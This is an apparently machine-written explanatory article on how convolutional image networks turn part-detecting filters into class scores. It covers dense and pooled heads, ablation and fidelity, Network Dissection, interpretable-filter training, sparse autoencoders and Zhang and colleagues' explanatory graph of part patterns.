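# How the parts learned by convolutional filters combine into dense layers and class scores

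## How a convolutional network turns filters into class scores

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises what an image shows. It takes the image as a grid of numbers and returns a number, called the class score, for each class on a fixed list, such as car or dog. The class with the highest score is its answer. To compute the scores, the network first passes the image through layers of filters, which are small detectors whose settings come from training on labelled images. Researchers have found that many filters respond to parts of objects, such as wheels, eyes or snouts. It is harder to see how the last layers turn those responses into a score, and researchers have arranged the parts into graphs, trees, logical rules and circuits to explain it.

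### From pixels to feature maps

A filter is a small block of numbers called weights. In convolution, the network lays the block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the block along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. For example, a 3×3 filter for a greyscale image might have weights of 1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right. On a patch with a bright left column (three pixels of value 1) and black elsewhere, the sum is 3. On the mirror image of that patch it is −3, and on a patch of even brightness it is 0. So the filter detects vertical edges whose bright side is on the left. The sums from all positions form a grid, called the filter's feature map, that shows where these edges are in the image.

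Before passing the map on, the network replaces every negative value with zero. This step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns the −3 into 0 and leaves the 3 alone. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the value at position (i, j) in the map of filter k as

f(i, j, k) = max(w_k · x(i, j), 0)

where x(i, j) is the patch centred on that position and w_k holds the filter's weights. Most networks also add a constant to the sum, the bias, which sets how good the match must be before anything gets through. The ReLU looks like a detail, but without it a stack of weighted sums would amount to one large weighted sum.

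Each filter in the second layer slides over all the first layer's feature maps at once, so it can respond to a combination of patterns, such as one above another. Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block. With each further layer, one position in a map covers a larger area of the image, and the patterns can become more complex. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced this build-up in the image network InceptionV1 to a car detector, whose weights favour wheels in the lower part of the area it covers and car windows in the upper part. Few filters are this specific, and Zhang and Zhu (2018) point out in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* that a single filter may respond to both the head and the tail of an animal.

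### Two kinds of head

The head is everything between the last convolutional layer and the class scores. It consists mainly of dense layers. Each output of a dense layer is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias. In matrix form, this is y = Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row for each output, and b is the list of biases. Heads differ in how many dense layers they have and in what the first one takes as input.

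VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, has most of its parameters in its dense layers. Five rounds of max pooling reduce an image of 224×224 pixels to 512 feature maps of 7×7 values each. The network flattens these into a list of 25,088 numbers and passes it through three dense layers with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. A ReLU follows each of the first two, and the last gives one score for each of 1,000 classes. The first dense layer alone has 7 × 7 × 512 × 4,096 = 102,760,448 weights, according to the layer-by-layer tally in the course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*. A thesis, *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), counts 138,357,544 parameters in the whole network, including biases, so the three dense layers hold about 89 percent of them.

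ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 values each. Its head averages the 49 values in each map into a single number, a step called global average pooling, and then applies one dense layer with 1,000 outputs. This layer has about two million weights. By 2020 this arrangement had become the more common one, according to *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020).

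The ResNet-50 head is easier to interpret than the VGG-16 head because each filter has one averaged response and one weight per class. Their product is the filter's contribution to that class score, and the 2,048 contributions plus the bias add up to the score exactly. In VGG-16, each filter enters the head at 49 positions, and each position has its own weight to each of 4,096 units, which makes 200,704 weights per filter. A wheel at the lower left therefore passes through different weights from the same wheel at the lower right. Two ReLUs follow, and whether a unit passes anything on also depends on the responses of all the other filters, so no single number in the head is the weight of wheels for cars. Lin and colleagues, who proposed global average pooling, described dense layers of this kind as a "black box in between" the convolutional layers and the categories.

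Average pooling discards where in the image a filter responded, so if the arrangement of parts matters, a convolutional layer must already have dealt with it. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed the dense layers before the final output from several networks, along with a few other layers, and put in one new convolutional layer, average pooling and a single dense layer. They then measured how often the right class was missing from the network's five best guesses. For a VGG network, this error rose only from 11.4 to 12.2 percent. For AlexNet, an older and shallower network, it rose from 19.5 to 26.3 percent, but adding two convolutional layers before the pooling brought it back down to 20.9. AlexNet's dense layers had apparently been doing something useful that further convolutional layers could largely take over. A network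 whose head only adds up filter responses can therefore still combine parts in more complex ways in its earlier layers.

### A toy network

The difference between the heads is easier to handle in a network small enough to compute by hand. Suppose the last convolutional layer has three filters, named wheel, window and fur, and that pooling has reduced each map to one number: 1 if the part is present, 0 if it is absent. A linear head might then compute

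car = 2·wheel + window − fur

dog = −wheel + 3·fur

A dense head might instead put a hidden unit, h, between the filters and the car score:

h = ReLU(wheel + window − 1)

car = 2h

For an image of a car with wheel = window = 1 and fur = 0, the linear head gives a car score of 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 and a dog score of −1. Under the dense head, h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the car score is 2. Networks usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The linear head's scores of 3 and −1 give a 98 percent probability of car. Scores of 13 and 9 would give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. This is one reason to study the scores themselves.

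A bicycle has wheels but no window. The linear head still gives it a car score of 2, but the dense head gives it 0 because the −1 inside the ReLU cancels the wheel. The two networks have the same filters, so the filters would get the same three labels in both, even though a wheel alone raises the car score only with the linear head. We can't tell how a head uses the filters from their labels, or from a record of which parts occur together and where, such as the explanatory graph, a layered graph of recurring part patterns.

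Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction in general terms, between information that is present inside a network and information that later computation uses. In an extreme case, the toy network could have a fourth filter that detects grass perfectly but has a weight of zero for every class. In reviewing the history of research on convolutional networks, Hu and colleagues note that a unit's selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to its importance for the task, although other experiments found interpretable units whose manipulation changed the network's behaviour. Whether a unit contributes causally to the output therefore has to be tested separately from how selectively it responds.

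### Ablation and fidelity

The most common way to test whether a network uses a filter is ablation, which means removing the filter, usually by setting its response to zero, and seeing what changes. Ablation gives these results for the toy network on the car image.

| Responses on the car image | Car score, linear head | Car score, dense head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3 | 2 |
| Wheel set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
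| Window set to 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the wheel lowers the car score by 2 under both heads, so this test alone shows that the wheel filter matters but can't distinguish the heads. Hu and colleagues warn that the same effect of an intervention can fit different accounts of what a component does. The solution is to find a test for which the accounts predict different results. Removing the window is such a test because it lowers the score by 1 under the linear head and by 2 under the dense head.

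Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that setting a value to zero in a real network may fail to remove a concept completely, or may disturb other concepts. They also argue that the altered responses may be unlike those of any real image, in which case the network's output may not mean much. They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable for measuring how well an explanation matches a network. That seems too strong as a verdict on ablation in general, because finding out what a network does without a filter requires removing the filter somehow. Their objections are still a good reason to ask what replaced the missing value.

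Fidelity is measured by a different kind of test, which leaves the network unaltered. A researcher builds a simpler model to explain the network and counts how often the two give the same output. Craven and Shavlik used the word this way in the 1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, where they turned small neural networks into decision trees (models that classify by a branching series of tests). They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network chose the same class, and accuracy as the percentage on which the tree was right. On a set of DNA sequences, their tree was right 87.6 percent of the time but agreed with the network only 85.7 percent of the time. Conversely, *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports simple linear models that tracked a network's output closely but predicted the data worse than the network did. High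 fidelity therefore shows that two models match, but not that either is accurate.

### Three demands on an explanation

"The same output" can mean the same class or the same scores, and a rule can easily match the class without matching the scores. For the toy network with the linear head, the rule "if there is a wheel, answer car" gives the right class for the car image, but it doesn't give the score of 3 or how much the window contributed to it.

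Kumar and Ahuja measured how wide this gap can be in a ResNet-50 that they had trained further on object photographs. They began with the weights of the network's own last layer, which are a perfect explanation by construction. Each class's weights have a direction, which sets the relative importance of the filters, and a length, which sets how strongly the whole pattern counts. When the researchers kept the directions but drew the lengths at random, the explanation still picked the network's class on 97.5 percent of images, but its scores were off by an average of 2.70 points across all classes. That is not much better than the 3.17 points for an explanation whose directions were also random, which matched the network's class on only 1.3 percent of images.

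Published methods show the same pattern. In Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, ICE, which summarizes a network's internal responses as a few concepts per class, chose the same class as the network on 98.9 percent of images, but its average score error was 3.33. A high rate of class agreement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation gets the scores right.

An explanation may also have to predict what happens when someone intervenes. Researchers propose circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections, as the mechanisms for particular behaviours. Olah and colleagues hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after someone edits its weights. An explanation can match the network's scores on ordinary images and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose every photograph in a collection shows either a whole car, with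 wheel and window, or neither part. The formula car = wheel + window then reproduces the dense head's car score on every photograph, 2 for the cars and 0 for the rest, so its fidelity is perfect even by the stricter test. But if we set the wheel to zero on a car image, the formula predicts a score of 1, while the network gives 0.

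## What counts as a part learned by a filter

The filters in the toy network came with names, but a filter in a trained network is only a block of weights. Researchers name it by running images through the network and comparing the filter's responses with what the images show. A claim such as "this filter detects wheels" therefore depends on which images they used, how the images were labelled, and how closely the responses had to match the labels.

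### Overlap with labelled regions

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give such claims an exact form. They treat a filter as a function f that turns an image into a response, and a concept, such as a part, as a function c that gives the probability that the image shows it. A similarity measure, sim(f, c), compares the two over a set of images. The filter's label is then the concept with the highest similarity among a list of candidates, C:

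label of f = the c in C that maximises sim(f, c)

To say that the filter detects the concept, rather than that no other candidate fits better, we also need a cut-off for the similarity.

The best-known method of this kind is Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). They use Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, textures and other concepts, many of them marked pixel by pixel. For each filter k, they collect the responses at every position in every image and set a threshold that only the highest 0.5 percent exceed. They enlarge each feature map to the size of the labels and mark the pixels above the threshold. Then they compare the marked pixels, M_k, with the pixels labelled as concept c, L_c, by dividing the intersection of the two regions by their union (IoU), with both summed over the images:

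IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

The filter counts as a detector of its best concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, since two 100-pixel regions exceed it if they share 8 pixels. A filter that responded perfectly to 24 different parts of equal area would have an IoU of 1/24, or about 0.042, with each of them, so it would count as a detector of any one.

The threshold also limits how high the score can go. It lets through about 0.5 percent of positions for every filter, so if windows cover 5 percent of the pixels, even a filter that responds only to windows can mark just a tenth of them, and its IoU can't exceed about 0.1. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units reach 0.04 even in ResNet, which Bau and colleagues had rated the most interpretable network. Some of those low scores may come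 from the threshold rather than the filters. Others may come from the labels, since a filter that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly however clear the concept is to a person, as *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges.

Early figures on part detectors are therefore mainly of historical interest. In 2018 Zhang, Wu and Zhu, in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, raised the cut-off to 0.2 and applied it to each image separately. For each filter, they found the part it matched most often and calculated how often it matched that part in images containing it. In ordinary networks trained to recognise six kinds of animal, this rate averaged 26 percent for VGG-S, 35 percent for AlexNet, 36 percent for VGG-M and 50 percent for VGG-16.

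### Three hard cases

The definition gives odd results when filters and parts don't match one to one. Suppose a filter responds to every head and every leg, and heads and legs cover equal areas. Ignoring the limit set by the threshold, its IoU is 0.5 with each, so it counts as both a head detector and a leg detector, and a method that reports only the best label omits one of them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, treat such mixtures as the normal case and split each filter into several graph nodes. Another solution is to allow compound labels. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a search that starts from the best single concepts, combines each with further concepts using logical operators, and keeps the combinations with the highest IoU. The label "head or leg" would score 1 here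 and describe the filter accurately, but it doesn't name a part.

The opposite problem arises when several filters share one part. If ten filters each respond to wheels seen from a different one of ten equally common angles, each has an IoU of 0.1 with "wheel". The network then appears to have ten wheel detectors, although each misses 90 percent of wheels. Removing one filter would affect only a tenth of the images with wheels, so someone who took it for the only wheel filter might wrongly conclude that the network hardly uses wheels.

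In the hardest case, no single filter corresponds to the part. Suppose filters A and B both respond to heads and legs, with responses of (2, 1) to a head and (1, 2) to a leg. The next layer can recover the head exactly by computing (2A − B)/3, which gives 1 for a head, 0 for a leg and 1 for both together. This network represents the head as a direction, meaning a fixed combination of filter responses.

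This example also shows why it is risky to infer a filter's role from its label. Filter B responds to heads, but its weight in the sum that detects heads is negative because its response is used to subtract the legs. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes two directions for each concept for this reason. The encoding direction is how the responses change when the concept appears, here (2, 1). The decoding direction holds the weights used to detect the concept from the responses, here (2/3, −1/3). The decoding direction can locate a head in an image, but to test how the network reacts to more or less of a head, the paper's method moves the responses along the encoding direction.

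With two parts and two filters, each part can have its own filter. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have filters by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose filters A and B output (1, 0) for a wheel, (0, 1) for fur and (1, 1) for a window, so the window has no filter of its own and is represented by a combination of the two. The next layer can detect windows with ReLU(A + B − 1), which gives 1 for a window and 0 for a wheel or fur alone. It also gives 1 by mistake if a wheel and fur appear at the same position, so two filters can represent all three features as long as wheels and fur rarely occur together.

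A filter that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Superposition would produce such filters, but so can other arrangements. The head and leg example has two polysemantic filters and no superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasizes this distinction, which matters in practice because a change of directions can completely separate features that are not in superposition but leaves some interference between features that are.

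### Purity and location instability

Overlap scores need labels for every pixel. Zhang, Cao and colleagues used two measures that need less labelling. To measure purity, they ranked the images by how strongly a pattern responded and kept the top images that together accounted for 30 percent of the total response. Raters then looked at the matching image regions and counted how many showed the same part. If 40 regions are kept and 30 of them show a beak, the purity is 75 percent. Raters don't need a fixed vocabulary, so they can recognise a part that has no entry in Broden, but they never see the weaker responses that make up the other 70 percent.

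Location instability needs only a few landmark points, such as the centres of the head, back and tail. The idea is that a filter that always responds to the shoulder should peak at about the same distance from the head in every image. Let p(μ̂) be the point in image I where the filter responds most strongly, p_k the position of landmark k, and w and h the width and height of the image. The normalised distance is

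d_I(k) = ‖p_k − p(μ̂)‖ / √(w² + h²)

and the instability of filter f for that landmark is the standard deviation of this distance across images:

D(f, k) = √(var_I[d_I(k)])

A filter's score is the average of D over the landmarks, and a layer's score is the average over its filters. Lower scores are better. For example, if a filter's peak lies 100, 120 and 110 pixels from the head in three images that each have a 500-pixel diagonal, the normalised distances are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.22, and D is 0.016. If the peak in the second image is instead on the tail, 300 pixels from the head, D rises to 0.18.

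Location instability uses only the strongest peak in each image, and only the images with the highest peaks (the top 100 per landmark in Zhang, Wu and Zhu's experiments). A filter that responds strongly to heads and weakly to legs can therefore look like a pure head detector. Since the researchers cropped the images around the animals, a filter that always peaked at the centre of the picture might also score fairly well without detecting any part. The distance from shoulder to tail changes when an animal curls up, so even a perfect detector won't score zero. The measure is useful for comparing filters on the same images, but its absolute value means little.

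### Training each filter to detect one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu changed the training so that each filter would learn one part of one category, instead of looking for parts in filters that were already trained. They did not specify which part each filter should learn. They added a second goal, the filter loss, to the usual goal of classifying the images correctly.

The filter loss compares each feature map with a set of templates. For an n×n map there are n² positive templates, one for each place where the part could be, and one negative template, T⁻, for images without the part. The positive template for position μ has the value

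t_ij = τ · max(1 − β‖[i, j] − μ‖₁ / n, −1)

at position (i, j), where τ is a small positive constant, β is 4 and ‖·‖₁ counts the steps across and down. On a 7×7 map, the value is τ at the centre, 0.43τ one step away, −0.14τ two steps away, and −τ from four steps on. The negative template is −τ everywhere. A feature map x fits a template T well if large responses fall on large template values:

p(x | T) = exp(Σ x_ij t_ij) / Z_T

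where Z_T makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss for a filter is the negative mutual information between its feature maps X and the templates:

Loss_f = −MI(X; T) = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x | T) log [p(x | T) / p(x)]

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Lowering this loss makes the feature map reveal as much as possible about where the part is, or that it is absent. Zhang, Wu and Zhu show that this amounts to reducing uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category, meaning the category that activates the filter most, and about where in the image the part lies. A filter that responds to both cats and dogs leaves the category uncertain, and one with peaks on both the head and the leg leaves the location uncertain.

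The network also applies a mask. It finds the strongest response in a map, multiplies the map by the positive template centred there, and sets negative values to zero. On a 7×7 map, only the peak and its four direct neighbours can remain nonzero. The network does this for all images, including those without the part, because the category is unknown at test time.

With interpretable filters, the average share of images on which a filter matched its best part rose from 50 to 77 percent for VGG-16 and from 35 to 65 percent for AlexNet on the six animal categories. Location instability on a set of 30 animal categories fell from 0.144 to 0.085 for VGG-16. The new networks also had an extra convolutional layer. To test whether this explained the gain, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, added an ordinary layer to AlexNet. On birds, this lowered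 the instability only from 0.167 to 0.157, compared with 0.095 for the interpretable version. Some of the improvement in part matches comes from how they were measured, because the researchers measured the interpretable filters after the mask had removed their secondary peaks, while the ordinary filters had no mask.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When a network had to tell one category from everything else, accuracy fell in every comparison, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. The largest drop was for VGG-16 on one of the three datasets, from 98.7 to 95.4 percent, which more than tripled the errors. When a network had to distinguish several categories, accuracy rose in every comparison, for example from 81.9 to 88.0 percent for VGG-M with six categories. These tests had at most 30 categories. Zhang, Wu and Zhu expect that accuracy may fall when there are many more, because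 each category then gets only a few filters. With the 1,000 classes of the original VGG-16 and 512 filters in the layer, at least 488 classes would have no filter of their own.

The method also assumes that each image contains a single object and that categories don't share parts, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye need different filters. The filters mostly learned to detect heads rather than other parts of the animal. Zhang, Wu and Zhu left out residual networks (such as ResNet-50), whose shortcuts between layers mix the patterns of different filters in one map. The method makes a network's filters easier to name, and the resulting network later served as the basis for a decision tree, but the names don't apply to the filters of an ordinary network.

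### Features that no single filter shows

Sparse autoencoders look for combinations of filters in a network that has already been trained. A sparse autoencoder takes the responses of all filters at one position, x, and approximates them as a sum of directions from a longer list:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Each d_i is a direction, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. The training rewards a close approximation but penalises using many features at once. In the two-filter example, it would ideally find three directions, one each for the wheel, the fur and the window.

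*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as filters. Earlier researchers had found filters in this network that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no filter. Gorton showed the network artificial curves and found features that matched the known detectors, along with others that detected curves at several of the missing orientations. The network had already been detecting these curves, but inspecting filters one at a time could not reveal it.

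Gorton also examined a filter that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last feature was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty grew, the combined feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened. This supports the idea that the filter was a mixture, but it also shows that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents the results as examples and doesn't estimate how many filters behave this way.

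The choice of which filters to analyse together also matters. Each later block of InceptionV1 runs filters of different sizes, such as 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, in parallel branches. Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. But in a later autoencoder for the whole layer mixed3b, many features seemed to spread across branches. The most specialised feature had about 80 percent of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch, while others had almost none there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated.

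Bozoukov (2025) continued with the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. Bozoukov's autoencoders keep exactly the 32 strongest features at each position instead of using a penalty. In mixed4b, the 5×5 branch specialised in animals in particular positions, such as facing left or right. In mixed4d, colour features relied heavily on a 1×1 branch, while features for animal parts typically had 40 to 60 percent of their weight on the 5×5 branch. So branches specialise, but a part such as a dog's leg still involves filters outside its main branch. Like Gorton, Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full catalogue.

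The most relevant layer for the step to class scores is mixed5b, the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1. In a preliminary experiment there, Gorton found that only a small fraction of features concentrated on the 5×5 branch, while most were more widely distributed. Bozoukov reports that a separate exploratory study by Gorton extracted interpretable features from polysemantic filters in mixed5b and traced a circuit to them from the layer before. If this result holds up, researchers could explain class scores by adding up contributions from features instead of from filters, apart from whatever the autoencoder failed to approximate. They could do this because InceptionV1 averages the maps of this layer and applies one dense layer, so a feature with direction d_i has a weight of w · d_i for a class whose filter weights are w.

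Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the final stage of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, trained on photographs of aircraft. Some of the autoencoder's features matched landing gear and windows, but others still mixed several things, and the features located parts only coarsely. A useful check on such names is to train another autoencoder on a network with random weights and see whether that autoencoder's features seem just as easy to name.

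### How far to trust a label

Whether the unit is a filter or a direction, its label comes from a limited set of images. Yan and colleagues calculated how far the measured similarity may be from the true one, meaning the similarity over all images of the same kind. For IoU, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error for every candidate is at most

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

where |C| is the number of candidates and n is the number of images in which the filter responds, the concept appears, or both. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023 if n is 10,000, but 0.23 if n is 100. An error of 0.23 would swamp Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. The formula doesn't apply to Network Dissection directly, because it treats each image as one independent example while Network Dissection counts pixels. But the thousands of pixels in one photograph of a wheel are far from independent, so the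 number of images is probably the better guide. The formula is also a guarantee for the worst case, and typical errors will be smaller.

Rare parts are the main problem because few images contain them. In a simulation of a concept that appeared in one image per thousand, Yan and colleagues found that some similarity measures became much less reliable than others. Simple accuracy stabilized fastest, but it is a poor choice for a rare part because a filter that never responded would agree with the labels on 99.9 percent of images.

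A filter's label may also depend on which images the researchers use. Yan and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 by drawing 100 random samples from their images, with replacement, and labelling the filters again for each sample. For each filter, they report the smallest set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text instead of hand-labelled regions, gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but sometimes identified a concept that Network Dissection had missed.

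A stable label can still be wrong. The guarantee that the set contains the right concept depends on that concept being among the candidates and beating all others by a clear margin. If it isn't a candidate, the same wrong label may win all 100 times. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lung but responds to markings specific to a hospital. If "hospital marking" isn't a candidate and the markings usually accompany cloudy lungs, resampling from the same images won't expose the error.

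### From named filters to an explained network

Much of the work on naming filters rests on an argument that researchers rarely spell out:

1. The network computes with filters, so filters are its units.
2. Each filter detects something that a person can name.
3. The name shows what the filter does for the network's answer.
4. A complete list of such names therefore explains the network.

Filters are the natural units for describing the network's calculation because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Reordering the filters, with their outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, but replacing them with arbitrary mixtures before the ReLU generally changes it. Filters aren't necessarily the natural units of meaning, though, because the next layer works with weighted sums of their outputs and can use any direction, as in the head and leg example. The missing curve detectors also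 suggest that meaningful parts sometimes don't match individual filters.

Polysemantic filters are the main problem for the claim that each filter has a name. A compound label such as "head or leg" is one way around this, but it doesn't identify a single part, even if it is accurate. Special training is another, but it produces a different network from the one that needed explaining. Sparse autoencoders may find better units, but the explanation is then about those units rather than the filters.

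Even a correct name doesn't show a filter's role, as the toy network's unused grass filter illustrates. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes this objection to Network Dissection. A good way to test the role is to ablate the filter and measure the change in the class probability. Researchers can also, as Doumanoglou and colleagues do, shift the responses along a concept's encoding direction and compare the resulting change with the effect of random directions. The objection to relying on names still holds, because the evidence about the filter's role comes from these experiments.

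Finally, a list of names leaves out how the filters combine, and the toy network's two heads combined them differently. Adding the head's weights to the list is enough only if the head is linear.

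## The explanatory graph of part patterns

The explanatory graph of Zhang and colleagues is meant to separate the different parts that activate a single filter, such as heads and legs, and to record where those parts lie relative to each other, which a list of part names doesn't do. Each node stands for one part pattern, meaning one of the recurring object parts that activate a filter. Each edge joins two nodes in neighbouring layers whose patterns tend to occur together at a stable displacement. The researchers fit the graph to an already trained network without part labels. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same method at greater length and adds a stricter test of how well it locates parts.

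The method keeps a peak in a filter's map as a part pattern if other filters have peaks nearby that stay at roughly the same distances from it across photographs. It discards peaks without such neighbours as noise. For example, a filter's map for a photograph of a horse might have peaks on the head, the neck and a fence in the background. If the peak on the head marks a real part, other filters should respond to neighbouring parts, such as the ear and the face, at similar distances in other photographs. The peak on the fence will have no such neighbours. The method sorts a filter's responses by position alone, without comparing what the image regions look like.

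### Responses as points in a cloud

The first step turns each feature map into a cloud of points. Let x be a unit, meaning one position in one filter's map, and let f_x be its normalised response. The number of points at that position is

F(x) = β · max(f_x, 0)

where β is a constant that the researchers set to 1. A response of 3 thus counts as three points, and a negative response counts as none. The researchers measure all positions on the image rather than on the map, so that they can compare layers whose maps differ in size.

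They then fit a mixture model, which describes a cloud of points as several overlapping clusters. Every filter has its own mixture, and each cluster is a node of the graph. For a filter with N nodes, the probability of a point at position p_x is

P(p_x) = Σ_V P(V) · P(p_x | V), with P(V) = 1/(N + 1)

The sum covers the N nodes and one dummy component, which has the same density everywhere in the image and accounts for points far from the position predicted for any node. The probability of the whole map is the product of P(p_x)^F(x) over all its units, so strong responses influence the fit more than weak ones.

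The cluster for a node V is a Gaussian, or bell curve, and its centre moves from image to image. Node V has links to several nodes in the layer above, which we can call its parents. Every node has a prior position μ, a kind of typical location. If the method has found parent V' at position p_V' in the current image, it expects V at

μ_V'→V = p_V' + (μ_V − μ_V')

and the density at p_x is N(p_x | μ_V'→V, σ²_V'), where σ_V' is how far the displacement typically varies. Only the difference between the two prior positions matters here. A horse's ear can be anywhere in the picture as long as it keeps its usual displacement from the face.

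For a node with M parents, the method combines the M densities as follows:

P(p_x | V) = γ · Π_V' N(p_x | μ_V'→V, σ²_V')^(1/M)

For the dummy component, the value is γτ. The constant γ cancels during learning, and τ, set to 0.1 in the experiments, controls how easily a point is assigned to the dummy. Zhang and colleagues show that the product is again a Gaussian. Its centre is the child's prior position plus a weighted average of the parents' shifts, with more weight on parents with a smaller σ. Because of the exponent 1/M, adding parents doesn't make the curve narrower. Fifteen parents, each with a σ of 10 pixels, give a combined σ of 10, whereas treating them as independent evidence would give 10/√15, or about 2.6. Keeping the wider curve seems right, since parents on the same object usually move together.

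Nodes in the top layer have no parents, so their Gaussians are centred on fixed positions in the image. This can work because the researchers crop each image around the object. Because the positions are fixed, a filter for birds' heads probably needs one node for birds facing left and another for birds facing right.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose positions are measured in pixels along a line. A parent has a prior position of 100, and the method finds it at 110 in the current image. Its child has a prior position of 60, which is 40 less than the parent's, so the method expects the child at 110 − 40 = 70. Let σ be 10, and suppose the child's filter has two equally strong peaks, at 72 and 130.

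The height of the bell curve, relative to its maximum, is exp(−(72 − 70)²/200) = 0.98 at the first peak and exp(−(130 − 70)²/200) = 0.000000015 at the second. To locate the child, the method picks the unit in the filter's map with the highest score,

S(x) = F(x) · P(p_x | V)

which is the peak at 72. The peak at 130 could win only if its response were about 64 million times as strong. Strength can decide between peaks that are close together, though. If the rival peak were at 80 and twice as strong as the one at 72, it would win, with 2 × 0.61 = 1.21 against 0.98.

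Most nodes have more than one parent. Weights are proportional to 1/σ², so if a second parent has shifted by only 4 pixels and has a σ of 20, the first parent gets four times its weight. The expected shift is then (4 × 10 + 4)/5 = 8.8 pixels, and the child's expected position is 68.8 instead of 70.

The density of a Gaussian depends on the unit of length, so we have to choose one to see what the dummy component does. With a unit of ten pixels, σ is 1, and the density at 72 in the case of one parent is 0.39. If the filter has no other nodes, the child accounts for 0.39/(0.39 + 0.1), or 80 percent, of the response at 72, and the dummy accounts for the rest. At 130 the dummy accounts for almost all of the response. The child and the dummy have equal shares about 17 pixels from the expected position. This division doesn't depend on the strength of the response, so the peak at 130 counts as noise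 even if it is the strongest in the map.

### Learning the positions and the links

The method builds the graph from the top down. It fits the nodes of the highest convolutional layer, locates them in every training image, and uses those locations to fit the nodes of the next layer down. Patterns in high layers tend to be large and distinctive, so they help to clarify the more ambiguous responses below them. For each layer, the method chooses the prior positions and links to maximize the probability of the feature maps of all the training images, given the locations found in the layer above.

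At the start, every node in the layer has a random prior position and no real parents. The algorithm then alternates between moving the prior positions and choosing the parents, for 20 rounds. It moves the prior position of V by the rule

μ_V ← μ_V + η · Σ_I Σ_x P(V | p_x) · F(x) · ∂ log P(p_x, V)/∂μ_V

where η is the step size, the sums run over all images I and all units x of the filter, and P(V | p_x) is the share of the response that V accounts for (80 percent at 72 in the example). For a Gaussian, the derivative is the distance from the expected position divided by σ². Each response therefore draws the prior position towards itself, and the effect grows with the strength of the response and the node's share of it. If the child in the example lies 2 pixels beyond its expected position in most images, its prior position will settle near 62 instead of 60. Peaks such as the one at 130 hardly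 affect it.

Next, the algorithm links each node to the M = 15 nodes in the layer above that best help to predict its position. In VGG-16 the layer above can have 10,240 nodes, which allows about 10^48 different sets of 15. The algorithm searches greedily, taking the best choice available at each step instead of trying every set. The result may not be the best possible set, and since the prior positions start at random, a second run could produce a somewhat different graph.

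The researchers fitted graphs to four networks. Two are residual networks, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152. Another is the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that compresses images and generates new ones, so it has no class scores.

| Network | Layers in the graph | Nodes per filter, lowest layer first |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional layers 9, 10, 12 and 13 | 40, 40, 20, 20 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | Three layers, with 128, 256 and 512 filters | 40, 20, 10 |
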